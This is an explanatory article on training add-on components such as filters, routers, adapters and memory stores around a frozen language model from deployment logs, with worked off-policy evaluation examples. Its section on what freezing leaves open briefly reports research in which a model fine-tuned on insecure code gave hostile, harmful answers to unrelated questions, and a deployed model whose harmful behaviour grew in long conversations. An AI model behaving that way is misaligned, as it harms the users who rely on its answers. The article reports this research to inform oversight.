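# Training add-on components from deployment feedback around a frozen base model, and how to oversee the changes

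## How a system can keep learning while its main model stays fixed

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. After release, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Many products built on such models keep improving in the meantime, because their operators record how people use them and train a smaller part of the system on those records.

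Suppose an online shop has a customer-support assistant that handles messages about late parcels, returns and refunds. A large language model drafts each reply, and a much smaller program, a filter, decides whether the draft goes straight to the customer or to a staff member. Every Sunday night the shop retrains the filter on the past week's conversations, but the language model never changes.

The large model is the base model, and engineers call it frozen because its weights stay fixed while the rest of the system learns. The filter is the component, the separate part that changes. The deployment log stores what customers asked, what the system did and what happened next. Feedback is anything in that log that helps show how well the system did, such as a thumbs-down, an edit by staff or a second complaint about the same parcel.

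The shop is invented, but companies run systems like it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the rental platform Airbnb. On more than 5,000 live cases, 40 support staff marked which of two suggested replies they preferred, whether they used it, and which help articles were relevant or missing. The pipeline retrained the search, ranking and writing models on a weekly schedule, whereas the older process had taken three months. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees at the chip maker NVIDIA. For every answer, the system logs the question, any rephrasing of it, the search results, the prompt, the safety checks and the time each stage took. User ratings are much scarcer. In three months the team collected 495 thumbs-down samples from a service that handles about 2,000 distinct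 questions a week.

### The loop in symbols

Write θ for the weights of the base model and φₜ for the state of the component in week t. For a filter, φₜ is a set of weights; for a store of written lessons it is the text itself. When a request x arrives, the system takes an action a with probability

π(a | x; θ, φₜ)

The function π is the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to every action the system could take. An action may be a reply, a choice of model, or a decision to hold a draft back. Over the week the log fills with requests, actions and feedback r:

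Dₜ = {(xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ)}, with each aᵢ drawn from π(· | xᵢ; θ, φₜ)

On Sunday night an update rule U computes next week's component from this week's component and this week's log:

φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, Dₜ)

There is no t on θ. All the learning happens in φ.

The rule U can take different forms. When the component consists of weights, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a standard rule, which is to choose the φ that minimises L(θ, φ) + λΩ(φ, φₜ). L measures error on the new data, Ω penalises changes that would distort what the system has already learned, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. If a shop picks a large λ, its filter changes slowly from week to week.

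Where the component is text, U may involve no training at all. *Memento-Skills*, a system that keeps written skills outside a frozen model, follows a policy of this form, *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains:

π(a | s, Mₜ) = Σ μ(c | s, Mₜ) · p(a | s, c), summed over every item c in the memory Mₜ

In a situation s, the retrieval rule μ picks an item c from the memory, and the frozen model p acts with c in its context. After the task, the system writes a new or corrected item to the memory. This changes the sum over the memory, and therefore π, while p stays fixed.

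The log Dₜ depends on φₜ, which causes much of the trouble with this kind of learning. Suppose the filter holds back 200 of a week's 1,000 drafts, mostly about refunds, and customers react to the 800 that went out. If 150 of the held drafts were good, the shop can't learn this from customers' reactions, and the next filter, which is trained on those reactions, has no reason to let refund drafts through. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) warns that a model "may directly influence the selection of its own future training data". It suggests adding some randomness to the system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. It also describes a harder case, in which two systems affect each other only through the people who use both. If the shop's filter slows replies, customers may start telephoning instead,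 which changes the telephone system's data too.

### Where a component can act

A component can do its work before the base model runs, inside it, or on what comes out.

Components placed before the base model determine what input it receives, or which model receives the input. A router sends each request to one of several models or specialist tools. The router in NVIDIA's assistant once sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the tool for public holidays, when the answer was in the company's policies. Other components choose among ready-made prompts or rephrase the question. A memory store supplies past cases and lessons, and an advisor, which is a small trained model, writes guidance for the large one. In the shop, the advisor could add "Check the delivery date before offering a refund" above the customer's message.

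An adapter is a small set of trained weights inside the base model that the system adds to the frozen ones as it computes. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W₀. With an adapter, the shop's assistant could write in the house style without any instruction in the prompt.

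Filters and critics come after the base model and pass, block, score or re-order its output. *Jev-DLC* (2026) describes one such system. A frozen model scores a list of possible actions, two small records of the user's earlier choices and corrections adjust the scores, and the system acts on the total.

Surveys divide the field in different ways. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first separates training that changes the agent from training that changes its tools, then divides the tools into those trained independently and those trained on signals from a particular frozen agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts by what changes, which can be the model, context, tools or architecture. Both schemes are good for comparing training methods, though adapters fit the first awkwardly because they are separate from the base weights but act within the model.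 Jiang and colleagues treat some of them as boundary cases. For oversight, it is more useful to classify components by their position in the system, because that determines what a reviewer can inspect. A person can read the lessons in a memory store and count the drafts a filter has held, but can't interpret an adapter's weights by reading them.

### Why operators freeze the base model

Some developers keep the main model fixed because they can't retrain it. Jiang and colleagues point out that many systems run on closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which customers can only reach over the internet. For developers who do hold the weights, the obvious reason is to save memory and storage. Hu and colleagues found that, for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to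 35 megabytes. At those sizes, one frozen model with a hundred adapters takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred customised versions of the whole model.

Freezing the main model may also reduce the amount of training data needed. Jiang and colleagues compare two systems that answer questions by searching documents. Search-R1, which trains the whole answering model, used about 170,000 examples. The other system, s3, trains only a small search model beside a frozen answering model, and it reached comparable accuracy with 2,400 examples. These are benchmark results, and the systems differ in so many ways that Jiang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to freezing alone.

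Another reason to freeze the base model is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data moves the weights in whatever direction reduces error on that data, and, as Krishnamurthy explains, this direction generally overlaps with the ones that earlier abilities depend on. A model trained on this month's refund policy can therefore get worse at tasks nobody meant to change. Freezing protects the base model from this, but the add-on component can still forget in the same way. When Airbnb retrained on a mixture of old and new annotations instead of only new ones, precision in its document search was 8% higher on historical data and also 4% higher on recent data.

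Operators also like being able to undo changes. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems as wholes, notes that an operator can correct or delete an item in an external memory without retraining anything. Swapping an adapter is nearly as easy.

The last reason to freeze the base model is that someone has already tested it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which describes giving a frozen support agent a memory of written rules, lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of changing weights. This is the weakest of the reasons, because the earlier tests did not cover the added component, and customers use the two together. If a new filter or set of lessons changes what customers receive, the system still needs testing, although the test may be smaller. Freezing is also not the only workable approach,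 since Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains all of a model's weights from live use.

### What freezing guarantees, and what it leaves open

Removing the component restores the original model. With LoRA, this holds even after an engineer has merged the adapter into the weights, because subtracting the adapter's update BA from the merged matrix recovers the original weights W₀, apart from rounding error. An operator who has kept the original file can reload it instead.

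That guarantee covers only the model. Detaching a bad filter does not take back the replies it let through or the refunds that followed, and it may disrupt other parts of the system. Sculley and colleagues describe correction cascades, in which engineers train one model to fix the errors of another and then a third to fix the second, until improving any one of them makes the whole system worse. If a shop has trained an advisor model around the quirks of its filter, the advisor may not work as before once the shop removes the filter.

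A rented base model may change even if the customer never modifies it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can change weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the model's address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

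Freezing the base model does not by itself limit what the system can do once a component is attached. The clearest evidence comes from adapters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes that no comment pointed out, once with a LoRA adapter on frozen weights and once by changing all the weights. Each version then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and an AI judge counted the answers that were coherent but misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways the training data never mentioned. The adapter version gave such answers 3.4% of the time and the fully retrained version 0.3%. This does not show that adapters are riskier in general, because the comparison covers one model family and a deliberately bad dataset, and full retraining on bad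 medical advice produced misaligned answers about 19% of the time.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a result about a one-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, with random, untrained weights. For any function in a broad class (roughly, those without sudden jumps, on a bounded region), there is almost surely a "soft prompt", a list of vectors placed before the input, that makes the network approximate the function. In the paper's construction, each vector encodes one sample point and the function's value there, and solving a system of linear equations makes the network's attention weigh the samples by their closeness to the query. The output is then a weighted average of nearby values, which becomes more accurate as the list gets longer. In this setting, the fixed weights place almost no limit on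 which of these functions the network can approximate, and the prompt determines which one it does. The proof does not apply to ordinary text, which cannot take arbitrary numerical values, so it is less relevant to a store of written lessons than to trained vectors.

Limits on behaviour have to come from elsewhere, usually from the permissions given to the component and the surrounding software. A filter that can only pass or hold a draft cannot write a new sentence, though a badly trained one can still pass the worst drafts and hold the best. Abbas and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. That restriction holds whatever the component has learned. A frozen base does tend to limit competence. Jiang and colleagues observe that trained tools remain constrained by the abilities of the frozen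 agent they serve, so a shop whose base model cannot follow its returns policy will gain little from retraining the filter.

### Behavioural drift and evaluation drift

Behavioural drift is an unintended change in what the whole system does over successive updates. For instance, the shop retrains its filter to catch rude replies and after two months finds that the filter also holds nearly every message from customers who write in broken English.

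Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure for it. Let gₜ(x) be the type of outcome that version t gives to request x, such as answer, abstain, escalate to a person or authorise an action. Drift between two versions is then the probability that the outcomes differ:

Dₜ,ₜ₊₁ = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

(This D is a number, unrelated to the log.) If the shop runs 1,000 stored requests through the old and new systems and 20 get a different outcome, D is 0.02. Some of the 20 may be improvements, so a person has to read them to judge whether the changes are good. D also doesn't count changes in wording or facts when both systems give an answer. Ten updates that each change 2% of outcomes could leave up to 20% different from those of the original system, and comparing each version only with the one before it would not show this total.

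Evaluation drift occurs when a score's meaning changes because the judge, the test cases or the traffic changed. For example, the shop's average customer rating climbs from 4.1 to 4.4 only because the filter now sends the angriest customers to staff, leaving the easy conversations to be rated.

In Airbnb's pilot, AI judges influenced both the training and the evaluation. An AI judge screened the annotations and removed 34.5% of the examples before the reply-writing model trained on them. AI judges also helped to score the retrained models on a tenth of the annotations, held out by date from the same stream. If the judges share a bias towards a certain kind of reply, training will push the model towards that kind and the evaluation will score it higher. Airbnb also had people compare replies side by side, and they preferred the retrained system's reply 60% of the time and the old system's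 33%.

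## What deployment logs can teach, and how to learn from them without being misled

To retrain a component, an operator has to turn each logged event into a label or a number, the r in the log Dₜ. The signals for this come from different people at different times, and none measures quality cleanly.

| Signal | Who supplies it | When it arrives | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs, stars) | The minority of users who rate | Seconds to minutes | Raters differ from non-raters, and a correct refusal can score worse than a pleasant mistake |
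| Accepted or edited draft | The person about to use the text | Minutes | Busy staff accept weak drafts, and some edits are a matter of taste |
| Follow-up complaint | The user, in a later message | Minutes to days | Users who give up leave no complaint, and some complaints concern the parcel, not the reply |
| Reopened ticket | The customer, through the support software | Days to weeks | Silence counts as success, and recent tickets have had less time to reopen |
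| Verified outcome | Another system or an auditor | Seconds to months | It exists only where there is something to check |
| Correction | A user or expert who knows the answer | The next message, or a later review | It may suit only that user, or be wrong |

The biases in the table follow from how each signal arises. Published measurements of their size in live language-model products are hard to find, so an operator has to look for them in its own traffic. One way is to have staff grade 200 random conversations and compare the grades with customers' ratings. Ratings can also be very scarce. NVIDIA's team collected roughly one thumbs-down for every 50 distinct questions.

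Delay also causes bias when some actions get feedback sooner than others. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose which stories to show on the MSN homepage. Using a day of MSN data, they reordered the clicks so that those on two popular articles arrived before all the others. The performance estimated during training was then 1.3 times what the trained policy achieved on later data. The remedy is to wait equally long for every item and then count any item without a response as zero. MSN waited ten minutes. The shop might need two weeks, because a ticket answered on Saturday has had little time to reopen by Sunday night.

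Waiting also has a drawback, because the data go out of date. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN traffic and then stopped updating it, it earned 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46% on the third. A shop's returns rules change more slowly than the news, so the shop can wait longer.

Complaints and corrections in a conversation carry more detail than a rating, but a program has to find them and decide what they apply to. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used one model to find such messages in real conversations and another to judge whether each should apply to every future user with the same question. The second model judged that only 47.9% should. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback,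 but others who ask for a pasta recipe may want meat.

They then asked models to revise the criticised answers with and without seeing the user's message. On real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the message and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% and 26% of the time. These figures are rough because an AI judge decided what counted as resolved, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On answers with planted errors, agreement was much better, at 0.81, and simulated feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

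An AI judge's opinion is a poor substitute for a user's complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a strong judge model both revisions from real conversations in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases when the larger model had written the revisions and in 54% when the smaller model had.

A single message can also call for several different changes. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and test each part against the original request. A part is a fix, and should change the system's default behaviour, if every fully valid answer must have the property it asks for, as with a factual correction. It is an optional refinement if only some valid answers have that property, as with a request for a cooking analogy. If the part is an unrelated request, such as one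 for a poem, it gives no information about the earlier answer. An operator who trains on whole messages risks turning one user's optional preference into the default for every customer.

### Why a log is bandit feedback

Corrections and edits point to a better answer, but the other signals describe only what the system did. If the shop sends a curt reply and gets a complaint, the log doesn't show how the customer would have reacted to a longer one. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't find out what the other machines would have paid.

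*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes such logs as biased and incomplete. They are incomplete because they lack the outcomes of the actions the old system didn't take, and biased because they over-represent the actions it chose most often. The old system also tends to choose those actions for particular kinds of request, which can make the worse of two actions look better.

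Suppose a component chooses between two prompts, A and B, for the frozen model. Of 1,000 queries, half are easy and half are hard. The logging policy, the rule in force while the log fills up, sends 90% of easy queries and 10% of hard ones to A, and the rest to B. On easy queries A succeeds 80% of the time and B 90%. On hard ones A succeeds 30% of the time and B 40%. B is therefore better on both, but the log looks like this:

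| Queries | Sent to A | Successes with A | Sent to B | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 450 | 360 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard (500) | 50 | 15 | 450 | 180 |
| All | 500 | 375 | 500 | 225 |

The raw average success rates are 0.75 for A and 0.45 for B. An operator who relied on them would send everything to A and get a success rate of 0.55, but sending everything to B would have given 0.65.

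*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives a more realistic example. If a chatbot gives more facts to people doing homework, and those people would use it more anyway, the log will show that facts are correlated with engagement. But adding facts to a conversation about someone's relationship may have no effect or annoy them.

### Three ways to estimate what another policy would have done

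An off-policy estimate uses the old log to work out how a different policy would have performed. Write π₀ for the logging policy, π for the new one, and ρ(x, a) for the average reward of action a on request x. The quantity to estimate is the value of π:

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · ρ(x, a) ]

**Inverse propensity scoring** starts by multiplying and dividing by π₀, which changes nothing as long as π₀ is never zero where π is positive:

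V(π) = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | x) · (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · ρ(x, a) ]

The actions in this expression now follow π₀, as they do in the log, so an average over the n logged records can estimate it:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The denominator is the propensity, the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. The estimate for "always use B" gives the A records zero weight and divides each B success by its propensity. The 45 easy successes count ten times each (45/0.1 = 450) and the 180 hard ones slightly more than once each (180/0.9 = 200), which gives 650/1,000 = 0.65. The same calculation for A gives (360/0.9 + 15/0.1)/1,000 = 0.55, and both estimates match the true success rates.

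With correct propensities, the estimate is unbiased but can have a large variance. B's figure depends heavily on 50 easy queries, each given a weight of ten. Across many logs of 1,000 queries, B's estimated lead over A would average 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.08, so A would still appear better in roughly one log in nine. If the logging policy had sent only 1% of easy queries to B, the standard error of B's own estimate would rise from 0.07 to 0.21.

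A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights at some maximum M. It lowers the variance and lets some of the bias back in. With M = 5, the example gives 0.475 for A and 0.425 for B, which is the wrong order again. Swaminathan and Joachims combine clipping with a penalty for uncertainty, and choose the policy that minimises

estimated loss + λ · √(variance / n)

A policy that often takes actions rarely tried in the log has a high-variance estimate, so it needs a larger estimated gain to be selected. The scaling of the loss can also mislead. If failures count as 1 and successes as 0, a policy that avoids every logged action gets a perfect estimated loss of zero. Rescaling the losses to run from −1 to 0 removes this advantage.

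**The direct method** uses no propensities. The operator fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of any action on any request, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a)

Its variance is usually low because no record gets a huge weight, but any average error in q̂ carries over directly to the estimate. If q̂ accounts for difficulty, it learns the four success rates and returns 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B. If nobody logged difficulty, it learns 0.75 for A and 0.45 for B, and more data of the same kind will only make these wrong estimates more precise. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trains a small decision model this way and finds that it beats the common practice of training only on the successes.

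**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the direct method's prediction and corrects it with the reweighted errors on the logged actions:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The poor reward model predicts 0.45 for B on every query. On the 50 easy B records, the actual successes exceed its predictions by 22.5, and on the 450 hard ones they fall short by 22.5. Dividing these differences by the propensities gives +225 and −25, a net correction of 200 over 1,000 queries, or 0.20 per query. Adding this to 0.45 gives 0.65.

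*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) brought the estimator from survey statistics into this setting and worked out its bias. Suppose Δ is the reward model's error, ρ is the true expected reward, and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the one used. The size of the bias is then the average of Δ for the direct method, ρδ for inverse propensity scoring, and Δδ for the doubly robust estimator. If the reward model is 0.10 too high everywhere and δ is 0.1, the doubly robust bias is only 0.01, and if either error is zero, so is the bias. The estimator does not remove the bias when the reward model and the propensities both miss the same thing. With the poor reward model and a propensity of 0.5 for every record, it returns 0.45 for B, the same as the raw average.

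A good reward model also reduces the variance, because the large weights then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards. If q̂ matches the four true success rates, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the estimate ranks A above B in fewer than one log in a hundred.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine labelled datasets, which they turned into bandit logs by revealing only whether one randomly chosen label was right for each item. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the typical error was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for inverse propensity scoring and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. But on a dataset of 336 items, the direct method had a smaller error than inverse propensity scoring (0.129 against 0.137), because a biased estimate with little noise can be more accurate than an unbiased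 one with a lot of noise. The doubly robust estimator was best or within 0.001 of the best on all nine datasets. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), a longer version of the work, also covers policies that change as they learn.

### Support, and why propensities must be recorded at the time

Reweighting cannot create evidence about actions the logging policy never took. π₀ must therefore give some probability to every action the new policy might choose, a condition called support. Suppose the logging policy had sent every easy query to A and every hard one to B. B's true value could then be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70, depending on how it does on easy queries, and A's could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, depending on how it does on hard ones. Inverse propensity scoring would give 0.20 for B without any warning, because the missing easy queries add nothing to the sum.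 Swaminathan and Joachims note that even an infinitely long log would not fix this.

Where there is support, the system has to log the propensity when it acts. In the worked example, an operator who saved the propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the right answer even if nobody recorded which queries were easy, because the propensities already reflect how the old policy treated them. An analyst who later sees only that each prompt got half the queries would use 0.5 throughout and get 0.75 and 0.45 again.

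Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by adding them to a day of MSN data. With correct records, the performance estimated in training was always within 5% of the performance on later test data. MSN's editors sometimes override the system's choice, and a faulty log records the editors' article with the probability of the system's choice. When 10% of the actions had this fault, the estimated and test performance differed by a factor of three. They differed by a factor of 8.7 when the input features included the chosen action, and by a factor of 1.2 when users' browsing history was replaced in 20% of the records. The shop could easily make a similar mistake by looking up "number of past complaints" on Sunday instead of saving it with the request, because the number may then include the complaint that the reply caused.

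Despite this, technology firms do not routinely log propensities, according to Athey and colleagues. Many systems draw an item from a distribution without calculating its probability, which takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large. Some researchers therefore reconstruct the logging policy afterwards. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) does this for tutoring software, using simple families of models for the old policy, and suggests more flexible ones to make the estimates more stable. If a reason for choosing an exercise left no trace in the log, no such model can recover it.

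Language models make propensities harder to use. A router with three destinations can save its three probabilities, but a paragraph of free text has a tiny probability even when it is an ordinary reply, so the ratios become unstable. Some providers return the probabilities of the words in a reply, but *OTROPE* (2026), which combines human grades with those of AI judges to evaluate a new model, points out that customers of closed models often cannot get them. When agents act in many steps, the ratios also multiply, so twenty steps at a ratio of 2 give one record a weight of about a million. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the ratios by training a model of the environment and simulating the new agent in it. This avoids the variance the ratios cause but, as with the direct method, errors in the model carry over into the estimate.

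### Learning to choose prompts by comparing sentences

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for avoiding unstable ratios in systems that choose among many prompts. A small policy sees the user and the query and picks a prompt a. The frozen model then writes a sentence s, and the user's response, such as a click, gives the reward r. With 1,000 candidate prompts, most have a tiny propensity on any given query, so ordinary reweighting is very noisy.

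Their method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), relies on the fact that the user sees the sentence and never the prompt. If the prompts "sci-fi" and "space" lead the model to write nearly the same film description, a click on one description is evidence about both prompts. A method that reweights prompts throws this away. DSO reweights sentences, using the probability that a policy produces a sentence by any route:

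π(s | x) = Σₐ p(s | x, a) · π(a | x)

where p is the frozen model. This alone would not help much, since two generated sentences are rarely identical. DSO therefore compares neighbourhoods of similar sentences with a kernel, a function K(s, s′) that is large when two sentences are close and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. Closeness here is distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Writing φ(s) for the neighbourhood of s, the estimated direction in which to change the policy's weights is

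(1/n) Σᵢ [ π(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) / π₀(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) ] · ∇log π(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) · rᵢ

The ∇log term is the change in weights that makes sentences like sᵢ more likely. The formula has the same shape as inverse propensity scoring, with neighbourhoods in place of single actions. To compute it, the training program goes through these steps:

1. Take a logged sentence and its reward.
2. Draw a prompt from the policy in training and have the frozen model write a new sentence with it.
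3. Compare the new sentence with the logged one using the kernel.
4. Give the new prompt credit for the logged reward in proportion to the similarity.
5. Divide by how often the old policy produced sentences in that neighbourhood, which a separate model can learn once in advance.

The kernel's width sets the trade-off between bias and variance. A wide kernel reduces variance by spreading each reward over many prompts, but it also treats sentences as equivalent when users may not. "You have 14 days to return this" and "You have 40 days to return this" may have almost the same embedding but very different consequences. A narrow kernel avoids that error but leaves fewer neighbours to learn from. The method also needs less support than ordinary reweighting, because the old policy need not have tried a prompt if it produced similar sentences with other prompts.

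Kiyohara and colleagues first tested DSO on artificial data, with vectors of five numbers in place of sentences. With 1,000 possible actions, DSO learned a better policy from 500 records than any of four other methods learned from 8,000: inverse propensity scoring, the direct method, the doubly robust method and a clustering method. The other methods' performance dropped sharply at 500 or more noisy actions.

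In the second test, a real language model, Mistral-7B, wrote short film descriptions, and the policy chose one of 1,000 keywords, such as "tragedy", to steer it. With 50,000 logged records, DSO's improvement over descriptions written without a keyword was on average five times that of the other methods. The rewards came from a model rather than from human readers. That model was trained on ratings from the film site MovieLens, which measure whether people liked a film, not whether a description appealed to them. The results are good evidence that comparing sentences reduces variance when there are many prompts, but they don't show how well DSO would work with real clicks.

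### The price of exploration

Every method above needs the logging policy to try different actions, so designers usually add randomness on purpose. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks an action uniformly at random in a small fraction ε of cases and uses the system's preferred action otherwise.

Suppose the operator in the worked example has switched to B but keeps ε at 10%. Half of the random picks land on A, so 50 queries in every 1,000 get the worse prompt, which causes five extra failures. After 10,000 queries and 50 extra failures, the estimated gap between the prompts has a standard error of about 0.034. With ε at 1%, reaching the same precision takes about 95,000 queries and still causes about 47 extra failures. Lowering ε mostly spreads the failures over a longer time, during which the customers or the products may change.

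However, operators can reuse the same exploration data to evaluate any policy with support, including policies nobody had thought of when the data was collected. The statistical error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared. An A/B test, which runs two policies side by side on live traffic, evaluates only those two. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of a billion policies evaluated with as much data as 21 A/B tests would need. Operators can use such estimates to screen an update before release, but the estimates still depend on future traffic resembling the logged traffic.

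MSN explored on 33% of requests for its logged-in readers, a large share for a site with tens of millions of users. The risk was small because human editors had already chosen the few dozen articles in the pool, so the worst outcome was a less interesting story. In A/B tests, the Decision Service raised clicks by more than 25% over the editors' ordering on one part of the page, and by 5.3% on another with ten times the traffic. A random choice between two acceptable ways to explain a refund is similarly harmless, but randomly releasing drafts that the shop's filter has held back could harm customers, since some of the drafts are probably wrong or rude. Paying staff to grade a random sample of the held drafts makes more sense, because it yields labels without sending anything to a customer. The stated purpose of *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data*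 is to avoid live experiments on people in tutoring software, although its method optimises immediate results rather than long-term learning.

Deployment logs already contain some of the necessary randomness, because a language model usually gives different answers to the same question. Athey and colleagues treat each exchange as an experiment with one participant. The operator generates a second answer that the user never sees, and records its features and how probable it was relative to the one shown. This doubles the cost of calling the model, but no user is deliberately given a worse reply, and the operator can make the second call later, on a sample of the traffic. The method estimates the effect of a feature, such as friendliness, together with whatever else tends to change when the model writes in a friendlier way. This is narrower than estimating the value of a whole policy.

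Operators can also buy feedback, which makes sense where users rarely rate anything. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that handles T queries but can pay for only m evaluations, from people or from a stronger model. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best model for each query. When each purchase covers the answers of all the models, the paper's upper bound on regret grows as T/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many purchases. When a purchase covers only the answer the user saw, matching that bound with six models takes six times as many purchases. The router buys feedback on the past queries that would reduce its uncertainty most, because buying it only on the current query can miss whole types of request.

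Exploration has to continue after a successful update, because the update can stop the logs from capturing the kind of evidence that justified it. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive machine. Its old logs therefore showed whether each machine would have recovered within any shorter wait, and Agarwal and colleagues could test those waits without experimenting. They estimated that a trained policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once such a policy gives up early, nobody sees which machines would have come back, so the operator has to keep waiting for some of them, chosen at random, to find out whether the policy still works.

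## Filters, routers and decision heads

Filters, routers and decision heads do not write text. A filter can hold back a draft or stop the base model from running at all. A decision head gives a probability for each option, so the surrounding software can act on the likely ones and pass doubtful cases to a person.

The best-documented deployed filters are in code editors. When the programmer pauses, a base model suggests the next few lines, and the programmer either presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. The operator learns within seconds whether the suggestion was accepted, and this happens many times an hour.

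### Filters that time suggestions

Early versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had such a filter. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar took the editor extension apart and found a "contextual filter score". A logistic regression computes it by multiplying each of 11 features by a fixed weight, adding the results and converting the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The features include the programming language, whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion, how long ago that was, and the last character before the cursor. If the score is below 0.15, the extension sends no request to the model. The filter does not seem to apply when the programmer opens Copilot's suggestion panel.

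The weights are in the extension's code, so anyone can read them. An opening round bracket before the cursor has a weight of 0.932, and a closing one has a weight of −0.999. All else equal, replacing the opening bracket with a closing one divides the odds by about 7, so a score of 40% drops to 9% and the programmer sees no suggestion. This is reasonable, because code that ends in a closing bracket is often complete.

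Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where the cutoff ought to be. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer the time spent waiting for it and reading it. With probability p the programmer accepts it and only has to edit it, and otherwise has to write the code anyway. Showing it saves time on average only if

p > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

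If reading takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the cutoff is (3 + 1)/(30 − 10), or 20%. Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times from logs. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variation. They therefore predicted only whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, and chose cutoffs that would hide few suggestions the programmer would have accepted.

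Their data covered two weeks of Copilot use by 535 programmers at Microsoft, with nearly 169,000 suggestions. The procedure has two steps:

1. A small model looks at the code so far and predicts whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. If the prediction is confident, it settles the matter, and a confident no means that the base model generates nothing.
2. If the prediction is uncertain, the base model generates a suggestion. Another small model, which also sees the suggestion, then determines whether to display it.

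Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model that takes the suggestion as input scores the accepted one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the model that uses only the code. The early step, which uses only the code, saves computation but makes less accurate predictions.

In a retrospective test on old logs, the procedure could have hidden 25% of the suggestions and would have avoided generating 13%. Programmers had rejected 95% of the suggestions it would have hidden. Nobody in the study worked with the filter switched on. GitHub later put a minimal version into Copilot.

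Logs also leave out what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%.

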